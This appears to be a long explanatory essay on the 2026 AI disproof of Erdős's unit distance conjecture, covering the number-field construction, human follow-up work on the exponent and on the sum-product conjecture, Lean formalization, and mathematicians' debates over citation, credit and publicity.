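Sébastien Bubeck described a similar advantage in *For centuries, math has been a human endeavor* (Johnson 2026). He recalled how taxing it was to keep all the parts of some of his past proofs in mind and make them fit together, and said AI can manage a more sophisticated construction. This fits Tsimerman's list of choices, since a person can think about each choice alone but has trouble adjusting all of them at once.

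### Why every fixed field looks the same

Sawin gives a more mathematical reason why people stopped before reaching the right construction. By his calculation, every fixed number field gives Erdős's bound again. If richer fields had given even slightly better results, someone would have noticed the trend and asked what happens as the degree goes to infinity.

A prime can break into more factors in a field of higher degree, and more factors mean more unit steps, but fewer primes break up completely. In a field of degree f with as much symmetry as possible, only about one prime in f does so, and each of these produces f factors, so the two effects cancel.

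The field formed by adding √5 to the rational numbers, which has degree 2, shows this on a small scale. Ten primes below 100 end in 1 or 9 (11, 19, 29, 31 and so on), and each splits into two factors, which gives 20. The prime 5 contributes one more. The remaining primes do not split, and the size of each is its square, so only 2, 3 and 7 stay below 100. That makes 24 prime factors of size below 100, compared with 25 ordinary primes. As the limit rises, the ratio of the two counts approaches 1. The same holds in every number field, so none can do better than the Gaussian integers in the long run.

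Sawin also considered whether small differences between fields might have offered a clue. The count of prime factors up to a limit X deviates a little from its average, mainly because of the zeros of the field's version of the Riemann zeta function. The deviations from these zeros are about as large as √X, which is more than the effect of the class number. But they rise and fall as X changes, so different fields are slightly better for different values of X. An expert who calculated this carefully would have found no reason to prefer any field, and so no reason to try a sequence of them.

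The cancellation happens only because the primes grow without limit while the field stays the same. It holds on average over the primes, so a field can still be exceptional for a few small ones. A given prime such as 101 is very unlikely to split completely in a typical field of degree one million, but a class field tower can be chosen so that it does at every stage. The model kept the primes fixed and moved up such a tower, where the average over all primes no longer matters.

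Sawin explains why nothing in the first calculation suggested making this switch. The Decoder summarises him as writing that it wasn't obvious to any human why the switch works, which is a broader claim, because an expert could still understand the switch at once when someone else makes it.

Arul Shankar, a number theorist at the University of Toronto, was familiar with half of the construction. In arithmetic statistics, which studies how number fields and related objects behave on average, people often fix a prime and count the fields in which it splits, so someone used to that approach would find it natural to fix the primes and vary the field. Shankar considers the use of a tower much less common, especially for a problem in a fixed number of dimensions.

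### How original the idea was

Shankar calls the result "a very 'human' proof", though an extremely ingenious one. He concludes that current models are more than helpers to mathematicians and can have "original ingenious ideas" and carry them out. OpenAI quoted this in its announcement.

Bubeck, who works for the company, was more restrained. He told Scientific American that the model "did not invent something fundamentally new that nobody saw coming" and "just executed like an amazing mathematician". His remark is more credible because he had no commercial reason to play down the result.

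The mathematician Keith Devlin makes a similar but stronger argument in *AI solves an 80 year-old Erdős problem*. He says the AI, like any language model, relied on approaches already in the mathematical literature. He thinks it contributed by assuming Erdős was wrong and continuing to apply known approaches until it found a counterexample. He adds that a graduate student who had done that would now be a celebrity.

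Devlin's first point follows from how language models learn, so it would apply to any proof they produced, however novel. It also applies to people, who learn mathematics from what others have written. His other point is about this proof in particular, and Tsimerman's attempt partly supports it. Tsimerman also assumed that Erdős was wrong and used number fields, but he gave up sooner. Effort alone would not have been enough, though, because someone could have worked for years on fixed fields, or on Tsimerman's fields of bounded degree, and still have been applying a known approach.

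The towers used in the disproof had already been used in coding theory and sphere packing. Alon and colleagues point out that both subjects deal with high-dimensional spaces, so using a high-dimensional lattice is natural there. The unit distance problem is about the plane, and nothing in its statement suggests using a space with thousands of dimensions and then keeping only two. The new ingredient was the growing degree, while the companion paper describes the construction of the towers as "not the novel part".

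On that reading, Shankar and Bubeck can both be right. The model's proof applies an idea that nobody had successfully used on this problem, and it needed no new theory. Shankar describes the proof as loosely a generalisation of Erdős's, and Bubeck did not say that the model merely looked something up. They disagree mostly about how much must be new for an idea to count as original.

Bill Gasarch, in Computational Complexity, suspects that the difference between combining known ideas and having new ones is very thin at most, and asks whether people are good at having new ones either. Lee tries to separate the two. She says breakthroughs need expertise, sustained effort and occasional leaps that change how people see a problem. She thinks AI excels at the first two, but that it is unclear whether it can make the leaps. The unit distance proof is an awkward test of whether it can, because switching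 from larger sets to larger fields changes how one sees the problem, yet Sawin could describe the switch in a single hint.

Sawin told Gizmodo that the reasoning was not much cleverer than in the best earlier AI solutions he had seen, though the idea was more technically intricate and the problem was much better known. He could see why people had found the idea hard to come up with, but people often come up with hard ideas.

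Shankar's judgement rests partly on the model's working. He saw it run through a wide range of ideas quite quickly until a paragraph beginning "Suppose optimistically that", and then work methodically to the proof. Recognising the right idea among so many would be an important skill, and Gowers later found it lacking in a public model in August. The impression of speed may come from OpenAI's editing, but the methodical final stretch is better evidence because it led to a correct proof.

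### How rare such problems are

In May, Litt told Scientific American that the model had been lucky to find "one of the cases where experts tried and missed something", but he guessed that such cases would soon turn out to be "actually not that rare". Gasarch, who wrote of a "perfect storm", allowed that they might be rare.

The number of later solutions clearly supports Litt's view. OpenAI's ten results came out on 1 August. In his 13 September essay *A beginning for mathematics* (Litt 2026), Litt wrote that AI systems were now "autonomously resolving major open questions", and that he expected the trend to continue for another year, hard as that was to imagine. In the October release, three weeks later, the model had fully solved about 6 percent of the problems it was given, more than twice DeepMind's rate in May.

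But his guess was about problems that experts could have solved with a short argument and existing tools, and a count of solutions does not distinguish these from hard problems. In May it was reasonable to suspect that any problem an AI could solve was fairly accessible. That inference became weaker as the models improved, and the local smoothing conjecture and the Riemann hypothesis are clear exceptions to it.

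In June a group of mathematicians called First Proof gave four AI systems ten problems that people had solved without publishing the solutions, so the systems could not have looked up the answers. Johnson reports that seven of the ten received at least one correct solution, and that in one case the model used a different strategy from the human one and impressed the referees. AI can therefore do more than find what experts have missed, though the ten problems may have been much easier than a famous conjecture.

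In its analysis of 3 August, Quanta says AI had been solving Erdős's problems in particular mainly because of their subject matter. Most are in number theory, combinatorics and graph theory, which have proved more accessible to language models than other areas. In May, Sawin had similarly found AI better at producing ideas in combinatorics than in areas that need more technical background and have fewer earlier papers to compare with.

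The problems also vary widely in difficulty and importance, which suits AI models because their abilities are just as uneven. The models of early 2026 could have solved almost nothing on a list made up only of problems like unit distances. On Bloom's list, they could start with obscure questions and work up to harder, better-known ones. By August the site had 565 solved problems and 652 open ones.

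Having Erdős's problems in one list was another reason for companies to test their models on them. Erdős had scattered the problems over more than 1,000 papers, but Jared Duker Lichtman of Stanford University told Quanta that the AI companies realised a single collection could serve as a benchmark. This makes it harder to tell whether Erdős problems are unusually easy for AI. If companies mostly test their models on Erdős problems, most of the problems their models solve will be Erdős problems, even if those in other areas are just as easy.

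The solutions in the October release came from most areas of mathematics, which suggests that the list mattered more than it seemed to in August and shows that subject matter was not a lasting barrier. The model was also stronger by then, so the release does not show that earlier models would have done equally well in other subjects.

Quanta also describes a case resembling Litt's first explanation, in which people fix on a wrong belief. In December 2025, Kevin Barreto, an undergraduate at Cambridge, and his friend Liam Price tried batches of Erdős problems on GPT-5.2. The model made little progress when they told it a problem was unsolved. They got further by presenting the problem as easier than it was, and by 4 January they had a solution to problem 728, for which nobody could find an earlier proof.

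## Will Sawin's response in new mathematics

By the Monday after OpenAI's email reached him, Will Sawin had decided to write his own paper. The AI proof showed that the exponent is larger than 1 but not by how much, and he wanted an explicit value that was not absurdly close to 1. He told Gizmodo that he asked himself at each step how he would do it efficiently. He found nothing wrong with the original argument, but said the AI "was clearly not trying to be efficient", and he changed almost every step. When he told OpenAI about the paper, the company had no objection and mentioned it in the announcement.

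### Sharpening the proof

Sawin had suggested that the companion paper use a single split prime, 101, and repeat its factors a huge number of times. That keeps the proof short but makes the gain tiny. In his own paper, he uses 22 primes, including all ten below 30.

Small primes are valuable because they give the same number of choices with fewer points. Allowing a prime p to occur up to k times gives k + 1 choices, while the number of points grows with p^k. But the AI proof and the companion paper need primes that split completely, and small primes rarely do. If a field contains several square roots, a prime must pass a separate test for each one, and only about half of primes pass any given test. The smallest prime that passes them all is therefore typically exponentially large in the number of roots.

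Sawin allows a prime p to break into factors of size p² instead of requiring factors of size p. This halves the number of factors but makes the primes 2, 3 and 5 usable. He then chooses how often each prime may occur, from 50 times for 2 down to 6 times for 179.

His other changes reduce the losses. The pigeonhole argument sorts the possible steps into classes, and he uses fewer classes and a sharper estimate of their number. He also builds the tower over a quadratic field chosen to keep the root discriminant low. The earlier proofs combined a low estimate of the number of pairs with a very generous estimate of the number of points. Sawin averages the ratio of pairs to points directly, which reduces the loss from the second estimate.

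The tower still has to be infinite. With 13 primes to build it and 22 to supply the steps, none of which splits in the quadratic field, the Golod–Shafarevich condition requires 13 + 22 + 1 to be at most 12²/4. Both sides equal 36, so there is no room for another prime. The resulting exponent is 1.014114. The paper is about as long as OpenAI's write-up.

Sawin's exponent is a huge improvement on the companion paper's, but the gain over n is still small. At n = 10^100, ignoring constants, the factor n^0.014 is about 25, while Erdős's grid has more than 10^13 unit pairs per point. Based only on the leading terms of the two formulas, the grid stays ahead until n has about 10^21 digits.

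By Sawin's estimates, his smallest set has more than 10^27,000 points. His field contains the square roots of 13 primes, so its degree is at least 2^13, or 8,192. He told Gizmodo that some people were disappointed because neither his paper nor the two before it gave an example for a particular n.

### The search for a larger exponent

Sawin wrote that he had not optimised his choices very carefully. His formula reduces the problem to choosing two finite lists of primes, the number of times each prime may occur, and the size of the window. A longer first list has the disadvantage of making the fields more complex, but the number of primes allowed in the second list grows roughly as the square of the first list's length. Thirteen primes in the first list allow 22 in the second, and 50 allow 549.

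Christopher Bryan left Sawin's theorems unchanged and used lists of 50 and 549 primes to get 1.031035, with a 150-digit calculation that tracks rounding errors. *Optimizing explicit unit-distance lower-bound certificates* (Emmerich 2026) treated the choice as a computer optimisation problem. The program first reproduced Sawin's value. Keeping his 13 primes, it then tried about 23,000 candidates in under ten minutes on an ordinary computer and reached 1.0152. A list of 67 primes gave 1.031. Emmerich could do this without being a specialist in algebraic number theory because Sawin had turned the number theory into a formula.

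Others worked in public on Bloom's forum and on MathOverflow, a question-and-answer site for research mathematicians. *Erdős unit distance exponent* lists their claims by date. These are the main ones, with Sawin's result first:

| Date in 2026 | Contributor | Exponent | Main change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 May | Sawin | 1.01411 | Sharpened every step |
| 21 May | mlewko | 1.03184 | Longer lists of primes, from ChatGPT 5.5 Pro |
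| 22 May | spiderduckpig | 1.03335 | Refined the Golod–Shafarevich step |
| 22 May | Naslund | 1.03447 | Made three further changes to the proof |
| 25 May | Naslund | 1.03583 | Counted lattice points more sharply |

The page marks every entry after Sawin's as unverified, but the entries need different kinds of checking. The values near 1.031 follow from Sawin's theorems by a finite calculation, and several people independently reached similar values with code or data that others can check. These values are about as reliable as Sawin's paper. For values of 1.033 and above, the contributors changed the proof itself, so someone has to check new mathematics as well as arithmetic.

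In early July 2026, Terence Tao gave 1.03583 as the best known exponent in *A digestion of unit distance constructions*, a post on his blog What's new. He took the figure from the same page, so it is not a separate confirmation. Emmerich also mentions claims from June of exponents above 1.036. The well-supported value is therefore about 1.031, the listed record is 1.03583, and the highest claim is slightly above 1.036.

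Much of this work was done jointly with AI. ChatGPT 5.5 Pro produced mlewko's lists, and the page describes Naslund's entries as a hybrid of human work and the same model. Computers are well suited to improving a known formula by trying many combinations. It took five days to go from 1.014 to 1.036 by the most optimistic count.

Bloom asked Sawin how far the method could go. Sawin showed that even if the class number causes no loss, the method can't give an exponent above about 1.243 unless someone improves two of its basic counting steps. So choosing better primes and fields won't be enough to raise the lower bound to the upper bound of 4/3.

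### An abandoned attack on the upper bound

Between 2015 and 2021, Steven Senger tried to lower the upper bound but got stuck. He released his notes on 27 May 2026 as *An incomplete attack on the upper bound of the unit distance problem* (Senger, 2026), giving the renewed interest in the problem as his reason.

He starts from László Székely's short proof of the n^(4/3) bound. Székely draws a circle of radius 1 around each of the n points. The points cut these circles into arcs, and there are twice as many arcs as unit pairs. Two circles cross at most twice, so there are at most n(n − 1) crossings. But any drawing of a graph with n vertices and E edges has at least E³/(100n²) crossings if E is more than 4n. Treating the arcs as edges and comparing the two bounds shows that E is at most a constant times n^(4/3).

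Senger supposes that some sets reach this bound. Almost every arc must then have about n^(2/3) crossings, and a fixed share of the points must have about n^(1/3) partners each. For the two points closest together along one of the relevant arcs, the thin crescents between the circles around them would have to contain about n^(2/3) points. Senger hoped this crowding would force another pair to be even closer, a contradiction, but he could not prove it. He had mostly given up when Katz and Silier published results that looked much stronger.

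His notes prove no new bound, but they record a failed approach that would otherwise have gone unpublished. Tao thinks the upper bound is extremely hard to improve, because Valtr's example attains it with a parabola in place of the circle. The AI proof does not show which special property of the circle could help.

### Checking the proof by computer

Human readers had checked the disproof easily because, as Victor Wang remarked, it was short. Sawin told Gizmodo that it was an ordinary informal proof and that someone could eventually formalize it.

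Formalizing the proof took only days. Logical Intelligence announced on 28 May, in *Aleph Prover Formalized Planar Unit Problem Disprove* (2026), that its AI system had translated the proof into 33,087 lines of Lean. Soltani Moakhar, Gholami and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Library*, later formalized it in 14,831 lines with a system built on Anthropic's Claude models. Their run would have cost about $2,480 at the normal price per token, but they used a flat $200-a-month subscription.

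Both versions assume the same two theorems from the 1960s, which Lean's library does not yet contain. One is the Golod–Shafarevich inequality, which supplies the d²/4 condition for an infinite tower. The other is Shafarevich's limit on the number of relations in the group of a class field tower. Specialists have relied on both theorems for decades, so neither is in doubt.

The risk is that an assumed theorem may be stated incorrectly in Lean. Lean can certify that a conclusion follows from its assumptions, but if an assumption is false as written, a flawless formal proof may establish nothing. After the first round of Logical Intelligence's work, the mathematician Kevin Buzzard found errors in the Lean statements of the assumed theorems, and the system corrected them in a second round. Soltani Moakhar and colleagues also had human experts compare their statements with the sources. The computer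 did the tedious checking, but people still had to confirm that the formal theorem matched what mathematicians understood it to mean.

*The uniform-constant Erdős unit-distance conjecture is false* proves a weaker result without such assumptions, using only Lean's standard axioms. It formalizes a one-page argument by Levent Alpöge that no constant C makes n^(1+C/log log n) an upper bound for all large n. This refutes the sharper form of the conjecture that OpenAI had put to its model, but not the upper bound n^(1+o(1)).

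### A construction in between

Tao describes a construction of similar strength, found with Anthropic's Mythos model, and uses it to explain how the new sets relate to Erdős's. By his rough count, if a construction multiplies t primes together in a field of degree D, log n is about D × t × log t and the exponent exceeds 1 by about log 2/log t. This excess shrinks like 1/log log n when D is fixed, as in Erdős's grid, but stays constant when t is fixed, as in the AI proof.

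The Mythos construction lets both grow. It builds its fields by adding i and the square roots of many ordinary primes, which is far more elementary than using a class field tower. Each new root doubles the degree, so D grows almost exponentially in t, and the excess shrinks only like 1/log log log n. Tao can easily imagine a history in which a human or AI found this construction first, as a natural change to Erdős's, and someone else then introduced the towers. The construction makes the disproof look closer to what people already knew than it did in May, although an AI also found this intermediate step, and only after the full result.

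Tao uses the name "vertical amplification", from a recent paper by Pohoata, for constructions that grow by raising the degree. The method had already been used to disprove a second Erdős conjecture.

### The sum-product conjecture

The sum-product conjecture says that a finite set A of numbers cannot have both few sums and few products. Let A + A be the set of all sums of two members of A, and AA the set of all their products. The numbers from 1 to 10 have only 19 different sums but 42 different products. The first ten powers of 2, from 1 to 512, have only 19 products but 55 sums. Erdős conjectured in print in 1976 that one of the two sets always has at least |A|^(2−o(1)) members, which is nearly as many as possible, where |A| is the number of members of A. He and Endre Szemerédi proved the first results, and the conjecture is usually named after both of them.

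Within about a week of OpenAI's announcement, Sawin, Bloom, Carl Schildkraut and Dmitrii Zhelezov disproved the sum-product conjecture for real numbers. Their paper, *The sum-product conjecture is false for real numbers* (2026), constructs arbitrarily large sets A for which A + A and AA each have at most |A|^(2−c) members, where c is a fixed positive number.

They start from a known example that falls just short. The set A consists of all products of a member of P, a run of consecutive whole numbers, and a member of G, a short geometric progression. P limits the number of distinct sums, and G limits the number of distinct products. But a geometric progression grows exponentially, so a long one would produce too many sums, and the example saves only a logarithmic factor.

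In a number field of high degree, the units can replace the geometric progression. A unit is an integer of the field whose reciprocal is also an integer of the field. For example, 1 + √2 is a unit because its reciprocal is √2 − 1. The powers of one unit form a geometric progression. A field of degree d with only real embeddings has d − 1 independent units, so a given range contains many more units than powers of a single unit. The number of units whose d coordinates all have absolute values between e^(−Y) and e^Y grows like Y^(d−1).

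Let G be this set of units, and let P consist of the integers of the field whose coordinates all lie close to a large number X. The count then goes as follows:

- Multiplying by a unit from G stretches each coordinate by at most e^Y, so A + A has at most a constant to the power d times as many members as A.
- The product of two units from G is a unit in a range only twice as wide on the logarithmic scale. AA therefore has at most |A|²/|G| members, times a constant to the power d.
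- If Y is large enough, |G| outweighs that constant, and AA has at most |A|²/2^d members.

Saving a factor of 2 would be negligible in one dimension, but in d dimensions the saving is 2^d. Because X and Y stay fixed, |A| is also roughly a constant to the power d, so the saving is a fixed power of |A|. The unit distance disproof also gains a constant factor in each dimension and lets the number of dimensions grow.

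The gain is again tiny. Bloom and colleagues sketch a calculation that gives c = 0.00000087, but warn readers not to take the number too seriously. *Sum-product exponent for the reals* reports that Ingo Althoefer had used ChatGPT 5.5 to raise it to 0.000719 by 28 May, but marks the improvement as unverified. The four mathematicians found it curious that they needed much less number theory than the AI proof used. They use class field towers to keep the fields simple, but don't need any prime to split.

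### Who did what

Bloom and colleagues say that the AI disproof inspired them to "revisit" the idea of attacking the conjecture with fields of large degree, so the idea was not entirely new to them. They used GPT-5.5 Pro as a sounding board early on, but they wrote every word of the paper themselves, and the main ideas of the final proof were human.

They credit the model with one lemma. The construction needs units to stay well apart, because otherwise different choices from G and P could give the same product. They had planned to cite a more complicated theorem by Andrzej Schinzel, but GPT-5.5 Pro suggested a short proof that if every coordinate of a unit u has absolute value between 0.618 and 1.618, then u is 1 or −1. The number u² + 1/u² − 2 is an integer of the field, and each of its coordinates is at least 0 and less than 1. The product of the coordinates of any integer of the field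 is a whole number, and it is zero only if the integer is zero. Here the product is less than 1, so u² + 1/u² − 2 is zero, which gives u² = 1.

Sawin told Gizmodo that AI models were very good at searching the literature and at proofreading, including for mathematical errors, but that he had not found them very effective at producing ideas. Asked whether AI was a partner or a search engine, he called it a tool. He still proofreads his papers himself, and he thinks that someone who uses an AI's idea should explain it in a way that shows their own understanding. He also found it "completely conceivable" that an AI would soon pick problems from recent papers and solve them, though he declined to make predictions.

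The sum-product result is the best evidence from these weeks that mathematicians could take an idea from an AI proof and use it on a different problem. Bloom (2026) explained the intuition behind both constructions in *Sum-product, unit distances, and number fields*, posted on his website on 31 May, so that others could use it too. On 7 June, a joking post on Computational Complexity (2026) announced that people had solved an Erdős problem with "a thought-to-be-obsolete tool called thinking". The joke has a serious side, since the sum-product conjecture is famous and nobody had picked it to make people look good.

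It is hard to say how typical Bloom and Sawin's success was. They had studied the AI proof before almost anyone else, and between them they knew the combinatorics and the number theory. Their success doesn't show that most mathematicians could have done the same, or that a model given the unit distance proof would have failed.

Later work confirmed that this kind of construction needs the degree to grow, as Sawin's calculation for unit distances had suggested. Lemley and Chew (2026) proved in October, in *The sum-product conjecture holds for fixed-field lattice product constructions*, that sets built this way inside any one fixed field satisfy the conjecture, however one balances the two parts. Because the degree has to grow, the new sets have no bearing on the conjecture for whole numbers, which were Erdős's main interest when he made it.

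## Victor Wang, Melanie Matchett Wood and Michael Harris on credit, consent and publicity

When Bloom, Sawin and their co-authors disproved the sum-product conjecture, they said which idea they had taken from the AI disproof and which lemma GPT-5.5 Pro had given them. Melanie Matchett Wood complains in the companion paper by Alon and colleagues that the AI proof lacks proper references to closely related earlier ideas. Victor Wang, another of the paper's nine authors, asks whether the people who had those ideas ever meant AI companies to use them. Michael Harris, a mathematician at Columbia University who was not one of the nine, argues in his newsletter post *About that Erdős problem* (2026) that the group wasted a chance to speak about the politics of AI while OpenAI prepared to sell shares.

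### Credit for earlier ideas

Wood does not list the missing references individually. According to the companion paper's abstract, the argument relies crucially, "at least in retrospect", on ideas of Golod and Shafarevich, of Ellenberg and Venkatesh, and of Hajir, Maire and Ramakrishna. Golod and Shafarevich's theorem supplies the infinite towers. Anyone who cites this textbook result by name credits them, but the other contributions are easier to miss.

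The disproof gets its unit steps by sorting products of prime ideals into classes and comparing products in the same class. Jordan Ellenberg and Akshay Venkatesh had made a similar comparison for almost the opposite purpose, to show that few classes become trivial when raised to a fixed power ℓ. If two of M small prime ideals differed by such a class, the ℓth power of their quotient would correspond to an actual number simpler than a sufficiently complex field allows. So no two of the M ideals can differ in this way, and the classes that become trivial make up at most 1/M of the total.

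In that argument a single number is enough for a contradiction, whereas the disproof needs exponentially many numbers and uses them. The size of the denominators also matters in the earlier argument but not in the disproof. Alon and colleagues point out these differences themselves. A referee would probably have asked for a reference here without suspecting anyone of copying.

Farshid Hajir, Christian Maire and Ravi Ramakrishna come closer to what the model did. Each split prime adds a relation to the tower's group, and the limit of d²/4 relations for d generators counts all relations equally. A sharper form of the theorem also accounts for their depth, which is roughly how far into the group a relation first has any effect. The tower is infinite if some t between 0 and 1 makes 1 − dt negative after adding t^k for every relation of depth k.

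The companion paper's tower has 5 generators and at most 6 relations, all of depth 2 or more. At t = 0.4 the total is at most 1 − 2 + 6 × 0.16, or −0.04. A seventh relation of depth 2 would be too many. But one extra relation at every depth from 5 upwards adds only about 0.017 altogether, so infinitely many of these deeper relations can be added. Hajir, Maire and Ramakrishna used this by choosing primes whose relations lie deeper and deeper. The AI proof contains a weaker version of their argument, in which the relations go down only to a fixed depth.

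Mathematicians are expected to cite work that influenced them, so when a paper omits closely related work, readers normally assume that the author didn't know of it and had the idea independently. Wood points out that this assumption fails for ChatGPT, which is in some sense "familiar" with all the previous work.

The opposite assumption, that the model took each idea from whichever paper contains it, is also unsafe. Wang thinks the model's working probably shows that it used the papers by Hajir, Maire and Ramakrishna. But their theorem would have made the model's careful balancing of primes against relations unnecessary, so a mathematician with the theorem in mind would presumably have used it. The model may have learned the technique without the result, or derived the weaker version from more basic theorems. A human author can usually give a useful answer when asked which happened.

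A more practical rule would require citing closely related work whether or not it influenced the author. The people who publish a paper can follow that rule even if nobody knows how the model got its ideas. OpenAI's staff rewrote the model's answer before releasing it, and they could have searched the literature at the same time, a task ChatGPT is good at.

The companion paper corrected the omission in this case. It cites the three groups, along with earlier counts of the numbers of absolute value 1 in a fixed field and earlier combinatorial constructions using infinite sequences of fields. But doing so took several number theorists who knew the literature, and nobody could quickly do the same for the 722 papers that OpenAI released in October.

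Those papers had a different problem. Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist who had worked towards the Unique Games Conjecture since about 2009, read OpenAI's proof of the conjecture on the night of the release. In messages that her husband, Aaronson (2026), quotes in *The Mathocalypse*, she called the citations "often irrelevant and confusing" and complained of "name dropping" without an explanation of why the earlier work could be used despite known impossibility results. A citation gives mathematicians little credit if readers can't tell what their work contributed.

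Wood also expects people to write many papers containing ideas that an AI suggested. A mathematician who gets an idea from a chatbot may not know that someone else published it first. Disclosing the use of AI, as the sum-product paper does, doesn't credit that earlier author. Wood asks mathematicians to work out and agree as a community on what proper citation means in such cases, but she proposes no rule of her own.

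### Wang's social contract

Wang asks whether Hajir, Maire and Ramakrishna had in mind, when they wrote their "beautiful papers", that an AI might use them to get headline results, possibly with large financial consequences. Better citations would not answer this question. He also asks whether everyone who posts work on arXiv, the free online archive of research papers, implicitly wants AI to have it too. He describes the understanding between mathematicians and AI companies as an "implicit social contract" that deserves further attention.

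One answer is that mathematicians have never controlled who uses their theorems, whether for profit or for fame, and most are pleased when others build on their work. Wang raises the question but doesn't speak for Hajir, Maire and Ramakrishna, who may be pleased too. OpenAI also published the proof, as a mathematician would have, so Sawin and others could improve it and apply its idea elsewhere within days.

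OpenAI did not share the model, though. Mathematicians who learn from free papers compete on fairly equal terms, because everyone else can read the same papers. OpenAI used the literature to help build a model that nobody outside the company could use in May, and then used the resulting theorem to advertise it. Wang's phrase describes this imbalance better than the use of any particular paper.

Individual authors can do little about how their work is used. Someone who stops posting papers mainly hurts other mathematicians, and theorems already in circulation remain available. The companion paper, for example, restates the result of Hajir, Maire and Ramakrishna and outlines how to adapt their proof. Mathematicians who want terms for the use of their work would have to negotiate them together.

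Harris ends his post with a quotation from Amanda Ianthe Greene, an environmental policy analyst, who says that AI was built on everyone's writing, art and research, and that everyone should therefore own it and share the profits. A reader replied that the social contract certainly needs attention, but wanted something different from it. The reader complained that mathematicians had been slow to treat AI as a source of new problems, particularly that of developing a theory to explain how AI systems reason. Working on such problems would give mathematicians more influence over the technology, but it would not compensate anyone for past work.

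### Harris's complaint about the nine

Harris places the announcement among the other news of that week. OpenAI and Anthropic were preparing to go public, and SpaceX had already filed to do so. New Nasdaq rules would add such companies to stock indices soon after they listed, so index funds would have to buy their shares. People with ordinary pensions would then share in the gains and losses of AI companies whether they wanted to or not. In the same week, students booed former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt at a graduation ceremony, and the US government again put off regulating AI.

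Harris thinks AI may be the most consequential political issue of the time, and he asks what the nine did with "this exceptional opportunity" to show that they had noticed. He says Wang came closest to meeting the moment. He quotes Wood's warning against hasty conclusions but says she did not address the concerns behind the public backlash. All he found from Gowers was a remark in brackets that solving lots of problems might be too expensive and "environmentally unfriendly" if models did not become more efficient. Harris also cites the writer Cal Newport's observation that few markets are smaller or less lucrative than academic mathematics, which implies that OpenAI wanted a success it could show to other customers and to investors.

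He has a point about the timing, because praise from leading mathematicians was worth more to OpenAI when it was about to sell shares than it would have been a year earlier. OpenAI had chosen whom to ask for comments, and none of the nine mentions the sale.

But OpenAI had asked them about a proof, and readers had reason to trust them on that subject. A joint political statement would have been harder to agree on and might have made their verdict on the mathematics look less impartial. Wang gave a similar reason for stopping where he did, writing that the future of AI seemed to him a complicated question "involving physics, materials, society, and the environment". Harris would answer that people no better qualified were already making the decisions.

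He underrates Wood's contribution. Someone who reads that a model has solved an 80-year-old problem and wonders whether to buy shares in the company needs to know how often the model fails. Wood says the result does not show this, and that many mathematicians know about AI's wrong proofs only from personal experience.

Her other warning is that AI will often convince people more easily than it can find a correct argument. This follows partly from AI's low success rate. Google DeepMind's system solved 9 of 353 Erdős problems. If it had claimed a proof for all 353, and readers had caught the error in 95 percent of the wrong proofs, they would still have accepted about 17 wrong proofs along with the 9 correct ones.

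Journal editors were already reporting a flood of plausible AI-generated papers with errors that mathematicians found hard to spot, according to a June press report by a journalist named Roberts, quoted in Simanaitis (2026). Checking proofs in Lean largely removes this danger. OpenAI was also more open about failures in October, so Wood's complaint applies more to the May announcement than to the later one.

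She ended her comment by calling for urgent planning on how to keep mathematics correct, acknowledge earlier ideas and preserve a high level of human understanding. Harris evidently considers such politics within the profession too narrow, but he was helping to write a plan of this kind himself. In Harris (2026), *Protecting the Values of Mathematics as It Adapts to AI*, published on 11 June, he explains that both optimists and pessimists worry about industry publicity. He says that newspapers and some scientific publications repeat it uncritically, and that it distorts people's idea of what mathematics is for.

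### Proposals on checking, credit and access

On 8 June Science News published Hulick (2026), *An AI math breakthrough sparks calls for new guardrails*. According to its summary, the disproof is correct but challenges how mathematicians check proofs, credit ideas and keep research open to everyone.

People were already arguing about how to check AI proofs. On 29 May 2026 Physics World reported, in *AI-led solutions of Erdős problems spark debate over the future of mathematics*, that there were too few qualified people to check all the proofs that AI produces. Translating the proofs automatically into Lean would let a computer check them. David Bessis, a former mathematician who now writes about science, objects that people cannot always follow a proof that Lean accepts, so they may learn little from it. He calls some companies' automatic translation "AI slop". François Charton of AxiomMath,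 a company that develops AI for mathematics, replies that translation can also go the other way, from Lean into a sketch that a mathematician can work with.

Bloom is less worried about automation. He told Physics World that particle physicists don't collect individual measurements by hand, and that the time it takes to prove theorems may have been a bottleneck for mathematics. The comparison only partly holds, because physicists use measurements to learn about the world, while mathematicians often want the proof itself.

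Bessis's objection hardly applied to the unit distance disproof, which people had read and simplified before anyone put it into Lean. It applied much better to the proof of the Unique Games Conjecture in October. Lean had certified that proof, but Moshkovitz found the paper impossible to read without help from AI. Charton's answer depends on whether such help is good enough. Moshkovitz found it somewhat useful. When she asked OpenAI's model Astra what one part of the construction achieved, it assembled an answer from claims scattered across the paper.

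The fullest set of proposals, the *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* (2026), came out on 2 June and makes recommendations to individual mathematicians, institutions, governments and industry. It leaves mathematicians free to decide whether to use AI but says they are responsible for keeping the discipline healthy. According to *Mathematicians warn of AI threats to profession as industry encroaches* (2026), 16 researchers worked on it for eight months after a conference in Leiden in September 2025, and the International Mathematical Union endorsed it. The researchers must have identified most of their concerns before they heard about the disproof.

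Scientific American reports that they modelled the 11-page text on similar documents about open science and data management. Rodrigo Ochigame, an anthropologist of AI at Leiden University who co-wrote it, could not remember a writing process with "so much debate for such a short text".

The London Mathematical Society's notice of the declaration lists the reliability of automatically generated results and the attribution of results among the issues. Wood had similar concerns, although she was responding to one proof rather than to AI in general. The declaration also raises the concern that if AI changes which results count as important, mathematicians who can't get the best models, or choose not to use them, will be at a disadvantage.

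Ochigame saw the disproof as part of a pattern in which companies announce results from models that nobody else can use and keep secret the information needed to assess them. This criticism is only partly fair to OpenAI, which published enough for outsiders to judge the proof but not what it meant for AI.

The declaration also has critics who share its values. Bachman, in *The Leiden Declaration*, appreciates much of the text but thinks that its recommendations do more to preserve the culture of mathematics than its values. If the main value is understanding, for example, a rule about who may sign a paper protects it only indirectly, while requiring readable proofs would help whether a person or a machine wrote them.

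### Statements and pledges since September

OpenAI's solution of the Navier–Stokes problem in September again raised the question of credit, this time for living collaborators. The European Mathematical Society's *EMS statement on Navier–Stokes announcement* (2026) called the solution a milestone, but noted that the paper names OpenAI as its author even though it acknowledges that mathematicians and AI models produced it together. The society asked for reflection on authorship, credit and open access to research tools.

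The day after that statement, 25 winners of the Fields Medal published the declaration "A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics". Howlett, in *25 winners of math’s ‘Nobel Prize’ decry the AI invasion of their discipline*, saw it as a sign of many mathematicians' growing alarm about the technology industry. The declaration had more than 7,000 signatures within a week, according to Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (2026). Gowers, also a Fields medalist, did not sign and explained why on his blog.

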